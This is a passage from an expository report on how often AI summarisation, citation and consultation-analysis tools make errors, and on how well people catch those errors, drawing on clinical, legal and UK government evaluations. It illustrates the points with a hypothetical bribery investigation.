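| Unsupported statements | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 (44% of errors) |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 (17% of errors) |

Unsupported statements were more likely than omissions to be major errors, but omissions were so much more common that they made up 77% of the major errors. A doctor who checked each note only for things the patient never said could catch at most 84 of the 370 major errors.

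The rates pool 18 versions of the system, some with prompts the team later improved, so they do not describe any single product. Several of the researchers worked for Tortus, which sells software for writing clinical notes. Each summary also covered only a single conversation. A summary of a thousand emails by different people leaves far more room for omissions, and checking every sentence to count them would be impractical.

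Evidence on summaries of many sources is thinner. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* also tested nine AI-written narratives, which describe what a table of studies shows. Reviewers rated eight of them good or medium. The narrative for the largest table, which covered 100 studies, had 0.2 errors per study, or about 20 in total.

### Summaries that widen the claim

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured one kind of distortion, the widened claim, in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, using 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten models. They looked for three changes:

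- The summary drops the limits on who the finding applies to, so that a result for some patients in a trial becomes a result for patients in general.
- It moves a finding from the past tense to the present, so that "the drug reduced pain" becomes "the drug reduces pain".
- It turns a description into advice, so that a treatment that worked in the trial becomes one that doctors should use.

Summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B made broader claims than the source in 26% to 73% of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. In a direct comparison, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation as summaries written by people (odds ratio 4.85, 95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, though all ten models tested now belong to earlier generations.

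Peters and Chin-Yee recorded whether a summary widened the claim, but did not grade the potential harm. Some of these changes are harmless, since scientists themselves often write in the present tense about well-established findings, and a short summary has to leave out some limits. Others could alter a decision. If the sales manager wrote that the agent "paid someone at the port last year" and this becomes "pays port officials" in the summary, the investigator may look for a continuing scheme that the email does not describe. Clinicians using Asgari and colleagues' scale would presumably rate many widened claims as minor, so the rates of 26% to 73% do not mean these models are dozens of times more dangerous than the one that wrote the doctors' notes.

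### References that do not support the statement

The same problems recur when a tool attaches a source to each sentence. To measure how often, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built SourceCheckup, a program described in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*. It splits a model's answer to a medical question into separate statements, opens the cited web pages and uses a language model to check whether they support each statement. Doctors' independent assessments supported its results.

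The researchers put 800 questions to seven models. Between 50% and 90% of the answers contained at least one statement that the cited sources did not fully support. GPT-4o with web search was among the better systems, but about 30% of its individual statements lacked support. Some of those statements may still be true, which may be enough for a patient looking for general information. But an investigator has to show where each fact came from, so a true statement with the wrong reference is unusable until someone finds the right one.

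Legal research tools search a publisher's own database of cases and statutes, which ought to make references more reliable. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these tools with just over 200 legal questions. It counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. By this definition, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research on about 33%.

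Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both had a hallucination rate of 17%. Lexis+ AI answered about 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI declined to answer, or answered incompletely, more than 60% of the time. Hallucinations therefore made up over two-fifths of Ask Practical Law AI's complete answers. A supplier can lower a hallucination rate by making its tool decline more questions, so the rate means little without the share of questions answered. The researchers also made many of the questions deliberately difficult, some of them with false premises, and ran the tests in 2024. Current versions might make fewer errors on lawyers' everyday questions.

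In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) ran the test closest to the port case. They collected 300 documents about US lawsuits and policy concerning TikTok, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM questions a reporter might ask, and labelled each sentence of the answers by type and severity of error. Overall, 30% of the answers contained at least one hallucination. The rate was about 40% for ChatGPT and Gemini but 13% for NotebookLM, which Google designed to answer questions about a user's own files.

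Few of these errors were invented names or numbers. More often, the tools described a document in a way its text did not justify, or stated one party's opinion as fact. The parties to a lawsuit dispute many of each other's claims, so omitting "the plaintiff alleges" changes the meaning. Searching the documents for every name and figure in the answer would not catch either problem. The checker has to read the passage and compare it with the answer to see whether both attribute the same claims to the same people, with the same degree of certainty.

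### Rates per sentence, per summary and per answer

An error rate depends heavily on what the researchers counted. The 1.47% in the test on doctors' notes is a rate per sentence. The notes averaged 29 sentences each, so there were 42 unsupported statements per 100 notes. If errors struck sentences independently, the chance that a note contained at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^29 = 35%.

The 30% error rate that Hagar and colleagues reported is per answer, while the rate for the doctors' notes is per sentence. The first rate is 20 times the second, but errors may have been about equally frequent per sentence in the two tests, depending on how long the answers were.

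The conversion is only approximate, because errors cluster. With GPT-4o and web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement. If the unsupported statements had been spread at random, an answer with five statements would have had an 83% chance of containing one or more. They must instead have been concentrated in certain answers, where they made up roughly 60% of the statements if all the answers were about equally long. A checker who finds one bad reference in an answer therefore has good reason to check all the others.

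A few of the results show how much the unit matters:

| Test | Rate as reported | The same result in another unit |
|---|---|---|
| Gartlehner and colleagues, with AI assistance | Major errors in 2.5% of data elements | Nearly 4 per study |
| Asgari and colleagues, omissions | 3.45% of transcript sentences | Nearly 4 per note |
| Asgari and colleagues, unsupported statements | 1.47% of note sentences | 42 per 100 notes |
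| Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o with web search | About 30% of statements | Nearly half of answers affected |

Even rates in the same unit may measure different things. Asgari and colleagues divided omissions by the number of sentences in the transcript (3.45%) and unsupported statements by the number of sentences in the note (1.47%). The ratio of these rates is therefore only about 2.3 to 1, although there were nine omissions for every unsupported statement. Magesh and colleagues counted a true answer with an unsupportive source as a hallucination, but it would have counted as correct in a test without references. Gartlehner and colleagues measured errors after a person had corrected the model's work, whereas the tests of references scored the tools' uncorrected output.

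An investigator choosing a tool can avoid most of these problems by running a small test on the case's own documents. Suppose two colleagues check ten two-page accounts against the emails they draw on. They find 12 unsupported statements, 5 of which could change a decision, and 30 omissions, 9 of which could. The investigator can then expect between one and two serious errors per account, on average, for this kind of material, which none of the published percentages shows.

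## Tests of tools that flag patterns across documents

A claim about a whole collection, such as "cost was the most common objection", depends on thousands of small decisions about individual texts, so nobody can check it by reading one passage. Unusually detailed tests of tools that produce such claims come from British public consultations, in which the government asks for views on a proposal and officials analyse the replies. The government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses.

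### From thousands of texts to one claim

The software usually works in four steps, and a person can intervene at each:

| Step | What the software does | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Propose themes | Lists the points that recur in the texts | Read a random sample of texts, then add, drop, merge, split or reword themes |
| Assign texts to themes | Decides which themes each text contains | Label a random sample without seeing the tool's decisions, then compare |
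| Count | Adds up the texts under each theme and ranks the themes | Decide what counts as one text, and what the percentages are percentages of |
| Flag | Picks out unusual texts, or groups that stand out | Read the flagged texts before relying on them |

Errors carry over from one step to the next. If a theme is missing from the list, the software cannot assign text to it, and the final count will omit that view.

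### The Consultation Analysis Tool

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a tool that the department developed with the UK's Alan Turing Institute, using Google's Gemini models. Horton (2026) reported in *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* that the department had put the tool into wider use by April 2026.

The tool proposes themes by going through all the responses several times in batches. It shuffles them each time because a text's position in a long input may affect how a model treats it. The tool then merges the overlapping lists of themes. It also looks for "golden insights", views that only a few people expressed but that could matter for policy. Officials read a random sample of responses and approve or change the themes, which takes one to five hours per 100 responses. Several models then classify whether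 each response expresses each approved theme, and the tool uses the majority result. Officials have to review the themes, but reviewing the assignments is optional.

The department tested the tool in two ways. In the blind test, people and the tool analysed the same responses independently. In the live test, which used real consultations, people started from the tool's output and changed whatever they disagreed with. The evaluators then compared the original output with the corrected version.

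| | Blind test | Live test |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of themes | 75% (124 of 165) | 90% (of 480) |
| Precision of themes | 50% | 91% |
| Responses in the assignment test | 9,098 | 720 |
| Recall of assignments | 90% | 93% |
| Precision of assignments | 71% | 96% |
| F1 score for assignments | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Same decision on whether a theme is present | 93% | 98% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.71 | 0.91 |

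The live figures probably make the tool look better than it is. If a reviewer left a theme unchanged because it looked plausible, that counted as agreement. The department acknowledges this risk, which psychologists call anchoring. When people drew up themes independently, the tool found only 75% of them, although Google advertises "up to 90% accuracy (various measures used)".

The blind test has weaknesses too. Only three of its 11 questions used answers from a real public exercise, and recruited online workers wrote the answers to the other eight. A language model determined whether the tool's themes matched the human ones, and it made some mistakes. The 50% precision may also be an underestimate, since some of the tool's extra themes could be real ones that the people had overlooked or thought unimportant.

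The 93% agreement on assignments sounds better than it is. Most themes are absent from most responses, so two reviewers will agree on many absences even if they rarely agree on what is present. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

With 93% observed agreement and a kappa of 0.71, chance alone would account for agreement on about 76% of the decisions.

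The department also compared the tool's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. Across ten questions, kappa was 0.56 between the tool and people and 0.52 between people. Most of these labels came from online workers. On one question from a real call for ideas about transport, two researchers who had developed the categories together reached 0.77 with each other, while the tool reached 0.60. The tool therefore seems to match briefly trained labellers, but there is less evidence that it matches a pair of experienced researchers.

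The department also used 3,612 answers to compare the tool's accuracy across groups defined by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and language. It found no consistent disadvantage for any group. However, all the participants were online workers, and the evaluators could not assess people over 70 or people without qualifications because too few took part.

### How assignment errors distort a count

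In the blind test, the tool assigned themes too often. Its recall was 0.90 and its precision was 0.71, so it would probably count about 27% more mentions than the human labellers (0.90 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 1.27).

The tool reports a 95% interval for each theme's percentage, calculated by repeatedly resampling the responses. The interval reflects how much the percentage would vary with a different set of respondents, but does not account for errors in assigning themes. For example, if the tool assigns a theme to 5,120 of 25,600 responses (20%), resampling gives an interval of roughly 19.5% to 20.5%. With the blind test's error rates, the correct figure would be about 16%.

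Officials can correct the count by labelling two random samples blind, one from the responses assigned to the theme and one from the rest:

Corrected count = (assigned × precision) + (not assigned × elusion)

If 71% of the first sample and 2% of the second express the theme, the corrected count is 3,635 + 410 = 4,045, or 15.8%.

The model's own confidence cannot replace these samples. The department had hoped to find doubtful assignments by using the probabilities the model gives its answers, but these were close to 100% for every assignment tested, including those that reviewers considered wrong.

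### The evaluations of Consult

Consult is a similar tool from the Incubator for AI, a UK government team. The first live consultation it was tested on was about Scottish rules for cosmetic procedures such as fillers. In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) had six expert reviewers divide up the responses and correct the themes the tool had assigned. The reviewers left the themes unchanged for 60% of responses, and the average F1 score was 0.76.

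The evaluation puts more weight on the ranking of themes, which it describes as nearly identical before and after correction. On one question, though, correction reversed the order of the top two themes. Consult counted 318 responses for the first and 277 for the second, but the corrected figures were 250 and 329.

Consult also often failed to flag responses that didn't fit its list of themes. It used the label "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where the reviewers added "Other", they removed "No reason given", so Consult had recorded people as giving no reason when their reason was not on the list. The reviewers later said that most of the missing themes had been in Consult's original long list, which they had helped to shorten. Human review of the list can therefore remove real patterns as well as false ones. Running a trial assignment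 on a small sample before finalising the list would help, as Makinson and colleagues suggest.

In the largest evaluation, 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to a consultation on reforming disability benefits (Incubator for AI, *Consult Evaluation*, 2025). In the first phase, two people separately corrected the tool's assignments for the same responses, and the F1 score between their corrected versions was 0.710. In the second phase, one person corrected the assignments for each response, and the F1 score between the tool's assignments and the corrected version was 0.816.

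The incubator concludes that Consult agrees with people better than they agree with each other. The comparison is uneven because every reviewer started from Consult's answer, so two reviewers who made different corrections moved away from each other as well as from the tool. The incubator scored responses from an organised campaign separately, and the tool's F1 score on these rose from 0.42–0.46 in the first phase to about 0.86 in the second. Experts had given feedback on the themes between the phases, but the evaluation doesn't establish why the score rose.

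A government announcement about a third exercise, on water regulation, makes another misleading comparison. *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. Consult had two chances to match, but each group had only one. If agreement means an identical set of themes, Consult's average rate of agreement with a single group could be as low as about 60%, which is about five percentage points above the groups' rate instead of 28.

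The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* announced that major consultations would soon use Consult without officials reading every response, though officials would still review the themes and the sorting on a dashboard. As in triage, reading only the responses the tool has filed under a theme can reveal those that don't belong there, but not those it missed. In the benefits evaluation, reviewers added themes almost three times as often as they removed them. Reviewing a blind random sample of all responses would catch both kinds of error.

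### Why most flags for a rare hazard are wrong

Hospitals use similar methods to learn from safety reports. Singh, Cosma and colleagues developed I-SIRch, a tool that labels safety concepts in maternity investigations. The later I-SIRch:CS work covered 188 investigation reports. *Unveiling Disparities in Maternity Care* (2024) analysed the same kind of reports using topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together.

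A team could read 188 reports to check the results. It is harder to search all the routine incident reports of a large hospital group for a rare hazard, such as a faulty infusion pump. Suppose there are 20,000 reports, of which 40 describe the hazard. A tool flags 90% of those 40, and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

| | Hazard | No hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 36 | 399 | 435 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 19,561 | 19,565 |
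| Total | 40 | 19,960 | 20,000 |

Only 36 of the 435 flags, about 8%, are correct. Most are false alarms because the 2% false-alarm rate applies to 19,960 reports, while the 90% recall applies to only 40. The odds that a report describes the hazard are 1 to 499 before it is flagged. A flag multiplies those odds by 45 (90% ÷ 2%), because a report with the hazard is 45 times as likely to be flagged as one without it. The odds are then 45 to 499, or about 1 to 11.

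A flag is a good reason to read a report. Staff who read the 435 flagged reports, about 2% of the collection, will find 36 of the 40 hazards. But about 11 of every 12 flags are wrong, so a flag is a poor basis for stating that a pump was faulty or a nurse made an error.

Counting the flags does not solve the problem. Suppose one hospital files 10,000 of the reports, including 5 with the hazard, and another files 2,000, including 30. The first will have about 204 flags and the second about 66, so a chart of flags would make the first look three times as dangerous, although the second has six times as many hazards. A rise in flags over time may also only mean that staff are filing more reports. The safety team should instead compare confirmed hazards per patient treated or per pump in use.

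A second tool with the same error rates could help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first tool's. About 32 hazards and 8 false alarms would then receive both flags, so 80% of the double flags would be correct. But two language models may well misread the same sentence, such as "no fault found with the pump", and the gain would then be smaller. The safety team can measure the actual gain by reading a random sample of the double flags.

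Users can also set the Consultation Analysis Tool to flag unusual responses, such as those that show technical expertise, describe personal experience or contain offensive content. The Department for Transport gives no error rates for these flags, so officials should treat each one only as a suggestion of what to read.

### Duplicates and denominators

A count of responses may largely measure how well a campaign was organised. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which reviewed water regulation in England and Wales, received 50,114 responses to its call for evidence, 96% of them through four campaigns. It merged campaign answers into the main analysis where the questions matched, and noted where this greatly increased the numbers. It reported separately on responses that followed a single template.

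Campaign responses are real views, so deleting them would be wrong. To check their effect on the totals, analysts can group identical and nearly identical texts before counting, then publish the totals with and without those texts. In the port case, 40 replies in a chain might each quote the same email about "port fees". A tool that counts emails would find 41 mentions, but the investigator would have one piece of evidence.

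The percentage also needs a stated denominator. The commission's summary lists nationalisation as a theme "mentioned in 19% of responses" to a question about priorities, but the 19% is of the 361 people who explained an answer of "other". That is about 69 people, or 4% of the 1,616 who answered the question.

### Rare views that the count loses

The Consultation Analysis Tool's human review is designed to find common themes. In the department's worked example, officials who read a random sample of 120 from 5,000 responses can be 95% confident of seeing all 15 main themes at least once, assuming at least 5% of responses mention each theme. If only five people point out that a proposed rule would stop ambulances reaching a hospital, the sample has about an 11% chance of including any of their responses.

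The search for golden insights partly addresses this. Reviewers in the live test kept at least 90% of the insights the tool proposed, but they started from its list, so the result gives little idea of how many it missed. The base-rate problem also affects counts of rare views. If 10 of 25,600 responses express a view and the tool wrongly assigns it to 0.5% of the others, the count will include about 128 false mentions. Officials should read every response assigned to a rare theme and judge the argument on its merits, whatever the count.

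The Incubator for AI left out themes assigned to fewer than 5% of responses when it measured how far Consult's rankings moved, so the test doesn't show whether Consult ranks rarer themes reliably. Counting responses also gives a professional body the same weight as one member of the public. The Scottish consultation had responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations, according to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*. One remedy is to have experts read certain submissions in full, as the water commission did with the long ones from regulators, companies and campaign groups.

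### Patterns that come from the categories

The choice of categories can create a pattern or hide one. If 30% of responses object to cost and 20% to safety, cost ranks first. If the tool splits cost into fares, taxes and building costs, with 10% each, safety ranks first, although nobody's opinion has changed. The method of grouping responses also affects how many themes a tool finds. Early in development, the Department for Transport tried four algorithmic ways of grouping similar points, which found between 58% and 81% of the themes that people had identified.

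The same problem affects patterns over time. Suppose the port company won ten contracts in five years, and a tool reports that nearly half of the payments to the agent came "shortly before an award". If "shortly before" means within 12 weeks, and the ten 12-week periods before the awards do not overlap, they cover 120 of the 260 weeks, so 46% of payments made at random times would fall within them. With a limit of four weeks, the figure would be 15%.

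The investigator should therefore fix the categories and time limits before seeing the results, and work out what chance alone would produce. If it is too late for that, the investigator can repeat the count with other reasonable definitions, or ask a colleague to draw up categories without seeing the first set. If the payments cluster before awards only under the 12-week definition, the pattern is not evidence of bribery, though the investigator can still use it to choose which emails to read.

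## Experiments on people who check AI output

Almost every safeguard described so far relies on the investigator noticing an error when opening a reference, labelling a sample or reading a flagged report. There is often an error to find. If each of the 40 statements in a two-page account has a 98% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55%.

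People who check mostly correct output are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without the checking they would otherwise do. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which reviews earlier research, this bias leads people both to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems that the machine did not point out. An influential 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), attributed such lapses to how people divide their attention.

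### What wrong advice does to experts

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of correct ratings by experience:

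| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Training in AI use does not remove the effect either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% on average and the other group 84.9%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss fell on the three cases with planted errors, it averaged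 about 28 points per case.

Both experiments compare wrong advice with correct advice, so part of the difference in results may come from losing useful help. A stricter measure, proposed by Goddard and colleagues in 2012 and described in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), counts only cases in which a person gave up a right answer for the machine's wrong one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an answer with sources from CORA, a tool that searches medical texts and answers with a language model. In 48 cases the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and in 17 of these (35%) the physician abandoned the right answer. Overall accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and physicians who had started with a wrong answer adopted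 CORA's correct one in 110 of 171 cases.

Some studies have found weaker effects or none. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the three other studies that did so found much weaker evidence of bias. The radiologists and dermatologists were also experts, but they worked on test cases, where a mistake could not harm a patient.

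Evidence from real consultations is harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers looked for signs that physicians had copied a chatbot's content into their notes. Software could not distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not. The physicians may have thought for themselves, or they may have ignored the chatbot. The comparison does not show how many of the chatbot's errors they noticed.

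Human checking clearly works for some kinds of error. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, which probably makes it easier to notice. Omissions may be particularly hard to spot, according to the review.

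None of these experiments asked people to check a long summary against dozens of documents. That task may well be harder, because the radiologists could see the whole mammogram, whereas an investigator who has not read the emails has little basis for noticing a wrong statement.

### Whether references help people catch errors

A reference gives the investigator something to compare with the statement, but it may also make the statement look more trustworthy. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured both effects. They gave 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictitious AI model, and half of the answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some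 with both and some with neither. These are the results for the wrong answers:

| What came with the wrong answer | Participants who rejected it | Average confidence in their final answer (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 5.47 |
| Links | 31.8% | 5.43 |
| Explanation and links | 23.1% | 5.61 |

Links alone increased the share of errors participants caught by ten percentage points. Links also raised confidence, although more than two-thirds of participants still gave the wrong answer. Explanations raised confidence without helping participants catch errors, unless the explanation contradicted itself. Participants rejected 30.3% of wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 16.7% of those with consistent ones.

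Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. People rejected 37.0% of the wrong answers when they opened a link, compared with 24.2% when they did not. The true effect of opening a link may be smaller than this difference, because careful people may be more likely both to open links and to notice errors. The links led to whole web pages, so readers still had to find the relevant sentence. References to the exact passage might help more, but Kim and colleagues did not test them.

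*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports another experiment, in which people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even random ones. Participants who checked the citations reported less trust. Checking may have exposed bad citations, or distrust may have prompted people to check.

Readers who open the references can still be misled. Chanda and colleagues asked each physician to judge whether CORA's citations supported its answer. These judgements were useful overall: CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support and on 65.8% of the others. But apparent support also made CORA's errors more persuasive. When CORA was wrong and the physician had first answered correctly, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 (35%)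 if one did.

The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good or bad citations at random, so the questions where a wrong answer came with a convincing source may have been harder. Still, these physicians had looked at the citations and judged them, so an instruction to check the sources would not have prevented their mistakes. In the port case, an investigator who opens the email saying that the agent "has taken care of the people at the port" may see it as proof of bribery because the summary has already suggested that. It helps to ask what else the passage could mean before deciding whether it supports the sentence in the summary.

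### When a person and a tool do worse than the tool alone

People usually do better with AI than alone, but the combination does not always do better than the AI alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared performance using Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. The combinations scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

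Much depended on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 over the people alone. Where the AI outperformed people, the combination fell 0.54 below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used equally accurate AI for two tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
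| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also be good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, the person who checks an AI's account of the port contracts should be able to write a good one unaided. Having the most junior colleague check it would save money but might add little. Explanations and confidence scores, which designers often add to help the checker, made no significant difference on average.

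About 85% of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of options, which are closer to triage than to checking a summary. The analysis also left out tasks that people or AI cannot do alone. An investigator cannot read 100,000 emails in a week, so working without AI is not a realistic alternative for that task.

Newer trials with language models have had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes three in medicine. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. In a later trial on managing patients' care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, and they did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. In the third, from 2026, AI gave either a first or a second opinion. Physicians did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but again the researchers could not show that physicians with AI did better than AI alone.

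### When checking costs more than it saves

Checks also use up time that the tool was supposed to save. A simple formula gives what remains:

Net saving = *T* − (*n* × *s* × *c*)

Here *T* is the time the tool saves before anyone checks its work, *n* is the number of statements, *s* is the share checked and *c* is the time per check. Suppose the tool saves the investigator 120 minutes on an account with 40 statements. The last column of this table shows the chance that the account still contains an error, assuming that 2% of statements are wrong, the investigator picks statements at random and catches 80% of the errors among them:

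| Share checked | Saving at 1 minute a check | Saving at 3 minutes | Saving at 6 minutes | Chance that an error remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 120 | 120 | 55% |
| A quarter | 110 | 90 | 60 | 48% |
| Half | 100 | 60 | 0 | 38% |
| All | 80 | 0 | −120 | 15% |

An article on the legal site Mondaq claims that properly checking an AI-written chronology "eats most of the saving", because verifying a statement takes nearly as long as establishing it. It also argues that checkers can't tell which parts of a summary need attention, because the wrong parts read as well as the right ones. The article offers no data, but its claim fits some kinds of work.

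One task in which people check AI output is answering patients' messages. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* puts the saving at about 20 seconds a message, so a reply took less than five minutes without AI. That leaves almost no time for checking. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), researchers warn that editing a draft may take longer than writing the reply. Unwanted drafts add to the burden. At a New York health system studied in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), the software drafted a reply to every message, but 80% of the messages never received a reply.

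The claim is less convincing when the tool replaces hours of reading. In Gartlehner and colleagues' comparison, people who verified a model's extractions still saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Kim and colleagues' participants spent 2.11 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.08 minutes when they did not, a difference of about one minute, even without a pinpoint reference. At about one minute each, the investigator could check all 40 statements and keep two-thirds of the time saved.

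But some statements take much longer to check than others. Suppose that 30 of the 40 rest on one passage each and take a minute each to check, eight combine several documents and take five minutes each, and two are claims such as "no director objected", which take half an hour each because the investigator has to search for counterexamples. The total is 130 minutes, which is longer than the time the tool saved. The two claims about absence account for 60 of those minutes. If the investigator cuts them from the account, or narrows them to what a recorded search already covers, checking takes about 70 minutes and the tool still saves 50. Pinpoint references make the 30 simple checks much faster but help little with the two claims about absence.

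People also tend to skip slow checks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. A tool that opens the cited passage beside the sentence, with a button to correct it, may therefore help people catch a larger share of errors and spend less time on each check.

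Whether a particular check is worthwhile depends on what an error would cost. The investigator should check a statement if

chance that it is wrong × chance of noticing the error × cost of leaving it in > cost of the check.

With a 2% error rate and an 80% chance of noticing an error, a one-minute check is worthwhile if an uncaught error would waste more than about an hour of work. For a five-minute check, the threshold is about five hours. A wrong date for when the finance director learned of the payments could easily waste that much time, but a wrong job title for a clerk probably would not.

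### Ways to organise the checking

Random sampling is a poor way to find errors in a single account. If one statement in a 40-statement account is wrong, a random check of ten has a 25% chance of including it. Sampling is better suited to measuring a tool's error rate over many accounts. By the rule of three, 300 randomly chosen statements without an error put the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, provided the checker would have noticed any errors. Even at 1%, about a third of 40-statement accounts would contain at least one error.

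Checking by risk means focusing on the statements most likely to be wrong. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) tests this on data extracted from scientific literature, with known errors in 15% of the records. Software ranked the records by how suspicious they looked, using tests such as whether values were plausible and consistent with related values. Reviewing the top 10% of the list found 64% of the errors, close to the 67% that a perfect ranking would have found. Reviewing the same number of records at random would find 10%. Most of the missed errors had plausible values.

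An account of the port contracts offers fewer such clues, though software could compare each date and amount with the cited email. The investigator can rank the remaining statements by their consequences and by how likely models are to get them wrong. Statements about who knew what, claims containing "first" or "never", and sentences that combine several documents would come near the top. Every statement that could change the decision needs a check, whatever its rank. Checking a small random sample of the rest can catch unexpected kinds of error.

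Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer gives people something to compare it with, which reduces over-reliance, according to the research that *Trusting the Tool* reviews. Some over-reliance remains, since Chanda and colleagues' physicians wrote down their own answers first and still gave up a right one in 17 of 48 cases. The investigator can't form an independent view of 100,000 emails, but can read the agent's contract and a dozen important emails before opening the account, then use Lojo's check for omissions, which compares the account with a list of details that could change the decision.

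The investigator can also look for omissions by reading every email that supplied text to the model. The earlier coverage record had 26, which would take less than half an hour to read at a minute each. This would not reveal what the search or triage had missed.

None of these designs measures how well the checker is working, but a manager can do so by planting known errors. Suppose the manager plants 20 errors in a set of accounts and the checker catches 15, or 75%. If the checker has also found 12 genuine errors, there were probably about 16 in total (12 ÷ 0.75), of which about 4 remain. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted errors, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from 51% to 91%, so anywhere from 1 to about 12 genuine errors might remain.

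The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. A checker who catches every altered date may still miss every place where a summary drops "the plaintiff alleges". Planted errors should also be rare, because a checker whose tool is right 98% of the time sees long runs of correct statements, and attention may fade. In the trial in Pakistan, by contrast, half of the recommendations in one group were wrong. The checker should know that the manager plants errors, and the manager has to keep a list and remove every one before anybody uses the accounts.

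### Models as checkers

A second model could do the checking in seconds, but an early test went badly. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet review a table of data that a person had extracted from ten documents on health and planning policy. They had planted 39 errors in the table by changing dates and policy types, swapping rows and columns, and inserting random sentences. Claude found only two of the errors. It confirmed nine of the ten wrong publication dates, missed all the swaps, and gave page numbers for cells whose contents were wrong. Those page numbers might reasonably have led a person to assume that the cells were correct.

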